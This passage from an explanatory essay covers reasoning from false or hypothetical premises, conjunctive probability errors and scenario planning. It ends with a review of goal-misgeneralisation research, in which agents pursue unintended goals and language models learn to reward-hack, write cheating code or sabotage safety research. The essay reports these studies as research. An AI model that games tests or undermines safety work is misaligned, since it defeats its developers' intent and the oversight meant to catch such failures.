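Such a total means that at least one estimate is wrong, but it doesn't show which. Experts who judged all the violent endings together may have thought of too few of them. Describing alternatives in detail is therefore a good way to find possibilities, but we still need to keep the probabilities consistent. One way is to estimate the probability of the broad category first and then divide it up. For example, an expert who gives 20% to all violent endings would then divide that 20% among the six.

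The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students for percentages in the health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% of students made this error, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when people are asked about frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's approach but much less so to his attempt to overturn the original findings.

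A reader can use the same technique on a scenario by asking in how many of 100 futures like ours the whole story would happen. This may remove the inconsistency, but it won't make the estimates accurate, because nobody has a sample of futures to count the way somebody could count the men in a survey.

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises being wary of the word "and". He thinks the Istanbul forecasters should have cut their estimate by a factor of at least four for the extra detail. But the right factor depends on what the detail is. Adding that a company's AI runs on computer chips hardly changes a scenario's probability, while adding that the company is headquartered in Toronto might reduce it by a factor of more than a hundred.

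### Stories that nobody believes

A story can affect people's judgement even if they don't believe it. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky describes people who hear about advanced AI and bring up the nuclear war it led to in *The Terminator*. They treat the film like an episode from a distant country's history, even though they don't think it is a prophecy.

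Yudkowsky had made the same mistake. Somebody cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that Vinge did not expect brain implants to increase intelligence much. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist. The only real evidence was that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps because of what he expected or because the plot needed it.

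Novelists and screenwriters have to entertain, which distorts what they write about. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom asking when anyone last saw a film in which humanity goes extinct without warning. A novelist also can't write "I don't know" and must give the hero one particular weapon, while a forecaster would spread the probability over several.

This matters most at the start of a discussion. Yudkowsky compares the plot of *The Matrix* to a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds in its favour. Someone who begins by debating whether the future will be like the film has skipped the first 98 bits, the reasons for considering that future instead of countless others.

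The scenarios discussed earlier include reasons for many of the choices behind them, so they are more than fiction. But the events in them are not evidence, though it is easy to treat them that way. The inspections worked in Plan A because the scenario was written that way. There may be a good argument for writing it that way, and if so, we should cite the argument.

### One comfortable premise after another

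People can also lose touch with reality by assuming whatever their plans need. In "MIRI Announces New 'Death With Dignity' Strategy" (2022), a mostly serious April Fools' Day post, Yudkowsky describes people whose scheme works only if some unwelcome fact is untrue. They reason that if the fact is true, everyone is doomed anyway, so they lose nothing by assuming it isn't. Then they meet another unwelcome fact and do the same. Yudkowsky thought this argument could justify one such assumption at most, and that people who use it rarely keep count.

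The number of assumptions in a scenario matters because their probabilities multiply. Suppose a researcher's scheme needs AI progress to slow down, models to reason honestly in writing, rival companies to share their safety methods, governments to notice the warning signs, and the public to support strict rules. If each has a 50% chance and they are independent, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. She is then planning for a very unlikely situation, even though each assumption is as likely to be true as false.

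If her scheme would reduce the risk of disaster by 40 percentage points in that world, its average reduction across all worlds is 1.25 points. A duller scheme that needs only the first assumption, and reduces the risk by 5 points when that assumption holds, has an average reduction of 2.5 points. Someone who argues that everyone is "doomed anyway" misses this comparison because they treat all the other worlds as lost.

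One reply to Yudkowsky, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, recommends thinking like a good player of the card game *Magic*. When losing, such a player looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays for them while staying realistic about the odds. If either of 2 cards among the 40 left in his deck would save him, he has a 5% chance on the next draw, and it makes sense to play as if one of them is coming. If he needs both in the next two draws, his chance is 1 in 780, and he should check whether another line of play needs just one.

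This is closer to Yudkowsky's view than the title suggests, because the player knows exactly how much he is assuming. But he also knows which cards are in his deck, while a researcher who hopes for a breakthrough usually doesn't know how many kinds of breakthrough would help or how likely each one is.

Planners can at least write down their guesses. *optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* describes an exercise with the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, in which people plan the solution to a whole level before making a move, writing down every step and giving each a probability. If the steps are independent, a plan with eight steps at 90% each has only a 43% chance of working. Players can then try the plan and see whether their guesses were good, which is harder with a plan for the 2030s.

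Multiplying probabilities can also make a likely event look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, and so roughly a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

The method that produced the 2% estimate has faults, though one result doesn't prove the estimate wrong. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances in the later stages should rise. If the six probabilities were 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 95%, their product would be about 23%. People are also reluctant to write down figures as high as 95%, and a list of stages can omit other routes to the same outcome.

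The researcher with five assumptions should therefore ask how likely the fifth is if the first four hold. Slower progress might make the other four much more likely, which would give her scheme a far better chance than 3%. A critic who splits a scenario into twenty steps and guesses 80% for each will get about 1%, whatever the scenario is about. It also helps to estimate the probability of the whole event directly and, if the two answers are far apart, to look for the reason.

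### Refusing to answer

None of this counts against a premise that nobody claims is probable. Philosophers ask whether we should divert a runaway trolley from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. Some people answer that they would call the police, which avoids the question of whether it is right to kill one person to save five. On the forum LessWrong, where much discussion of alignment takes place, this is called "fighting the hypothetical".

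A related mistake is to believe that a hypothetical situation doesn't matter if it could never occur. Chris Leong named this the "direct application fallacy". One of his examples is the formula 10/(*x*(*x* − 5)), where *x* is a number of people. The formula divides by zero when *x* is 0, which somebody might dismiss because there is always at least one person present. But it also divides by zero when *x* is 5, and anyone who had taken the impossible case seriously would probably have noticed that. Leong suggests asking how the speaker will connect an unrealistic case to reality, instead of assuming that it has no connection.

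His critics replied that an answer can have some value and still not be worth the time it takes to find. We could work out the best strategy for chess on a board with 65 squares, but hardly anybody would need it. One critic also thought that anyone who proposes an unrealistic case should explain its relevance at the start. This seems fair, since the listener can't object to a connection that nobody has described.

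*A note on hypotheticals* proposes the stricter rule that the solution to a hypothetical problem is useful only if it solves the original problem when we translate it back. This rule is good for plans but too strict for counterexamples, since the traffic paradox refuted a general claim without solving any city's traffic problems. The note also mentions that people sometimes suppose something to show that it is false.

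Calling a premise unrealistic is a strong objection if the premise is meant as a forecast or a close approximation, but a weak one if it was chosen to make a task easier.

### A six-step check

Anyone who writes or reads an argument from a false premise can check it in six steps.

1. State the premise precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it holds in a given case.
2. State its purpose, such as setting a bound, refuting a general claim or isolating one difficulty.
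3. List the accompanying changes. For an alternative history, Tetlock and Belkin's tests help with this.
4. Find the essential assumptions.
5. Relax those assumptions, beginning with the ones furthest from the truth.
6. Name an observation that would show that the conclusion doesn't carry over to real systems.

The last step, identifying an observation that would count against the conclusion, is easy to leave out. If no such observation is possible, the conclusion may still be a valid theorem, but it isn't yet a claim about how real AI systems behave.

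### A reward that is exactly right

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. When a system behaves badly, people often blame the reward, but suppose the reward was exactly right.

The premise could mean that the reward ranks every possible outcome correctly, or only those that occur in training. We'll assume the second, which means that in every training situation, the system gets the higher reward for whichever outcome its designers would prefer.

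The scenario is used to look for a counterexample to the claim that a system trained with the right reward will learn to pursue what its designers want. The premise doesn't quite support the stronger conclusion that no other reward could do better, because trainers sometimes get good results from a reward that doesn't exactly match what they want, such as a bonus for each step in the right direction.

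The main other change the premise requires is that somebody or something can judge every training outcome correctly, including work too complicated for people to follow. If this perfect judge were still available after training, it could approve or reject each action before the system took it, and little of the problem would remain. So we must also assume that the judge works only during training, perhaps because it is very slow. A perfect judge would also remove any advantage in flattering or deceiving the people who grade the system. We hold fixed how neural networks learn and the limited range of situations in which developers train them.

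Researchers have made the premise true in simulated worlds simple enough for a few lines of code to serve as a perfect judge. In "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. They wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for doing so. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

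In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys, and keys were scarce in training. When there were plenty of keys, it collected many more than it could use. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

Shah, Varma and colleagues gave further examples in "Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals" (2022). One agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert partner that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, although it kept losing points. They also gave the language model Gopher worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown numbers, in which the assistant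 asked for each unknown before answering. When the model had to add 6 and 2, it output "What's 6?" The examples were all correct, but they fitted both "ask for what you need to know" and "always ask a question first".

The general claim is therefore false. Whether the result matters outside these small worlds depends on its essential assumptions, which the table lists for the coin game.

| Essential assumption | What happens if it doesn't hold |
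|---|---|
| In training, the coin is always at the end of the level | The agent ignores the coin less often |
| After training, the coin is somewhere else | The agent still gets the coin, whichever goal it has learned |
| The agent keeps its skills | It fails clumsily, for example by falling into a pit |
| Nobody trains it further | It stops earning rewards and will probably learn to look for the coin |

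Langosco and colleagues relaxed the first assumption by placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels. This made the failure much less common, probably because agents that ignored the coin then lost reward. If the coin is elsewhere in 2% of levels, an agent that always ignores it there loses 2% of its reward, so training favours agents that look for the coin. If the share is exactly zero, both goals earn the same reward, however long training lasts. Norton's infinite cylinder is another case where exactly zero differs from very small.

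Designers can separate two goals in this way only if they have thought of both and can build a situation in which the goals lead to different behaviour. That is easy for "get the coin" and "run to the right". It is much harder for "do what people want" and "do what people want as long as they are in control", because nobody can safely put a powerful system in a situation where people have really lost control. Designers could simulate such a situation, but the system might recognise the simulation.

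Further training also helps only if the first mistakes do little harm. Losing a few games is harmless, but an AI that runs a power station might do serious damage before anyone corrects it.

To test whether the lesson of the coin game carries over to language models, researchers could train several models with accurate marks on tasks where the intended goal and some rival goal always coincide, then test them on tasks where the two differ. If nearly all the models pursued the intended goal, the coin game would be a poor guide to language models. This could well happen, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, while the agent in the coin game was trained only on the game's levels.

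Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner ran a related experiment in "Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels" (2025). They told a language model to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that merely passed the tests. They then trained the model on only its honest answers, with the instruction to cheat removed. After this training, the model cheated more often than before. The researchers attribute this to the reasoning in those answers, which still dwelt on cheating and which the model also learned from.

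A critic could say that the marks weren't exactly right, since the designers would also have preferred reasoning that didn't dwell on cheating. We would then have to return to the first step, because the premise mentioned only outcomes. If it must also cover reasoning, a perfect reward is even further from anything developers have. We can't use this experiment as a counterexample to that stricter premise, though it is still a warning to anyone who marks only final answers.

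In other experiments, the training signal itself was bad. In "Emergent Misalignment", Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it gave users code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

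Anthropic found something similar in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (2025). Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. When their instructions had said that the cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

These two studies can't test the premise, because the reward or the examples were wrong. But they support the explanation behind the coin game, that a system can learn quite different things from the same behaviour, depending on what else fits the examples. They also make it less likely that language models simply infer what their trainers meant. None of the three language-model studies measured how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers set up the conditions to produce it. If accurate marks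 on a wide range of tasks produced the intended goal in nearly every model, a right reward would still not guarantee that goal, but developers would have much less reason to worry about it.
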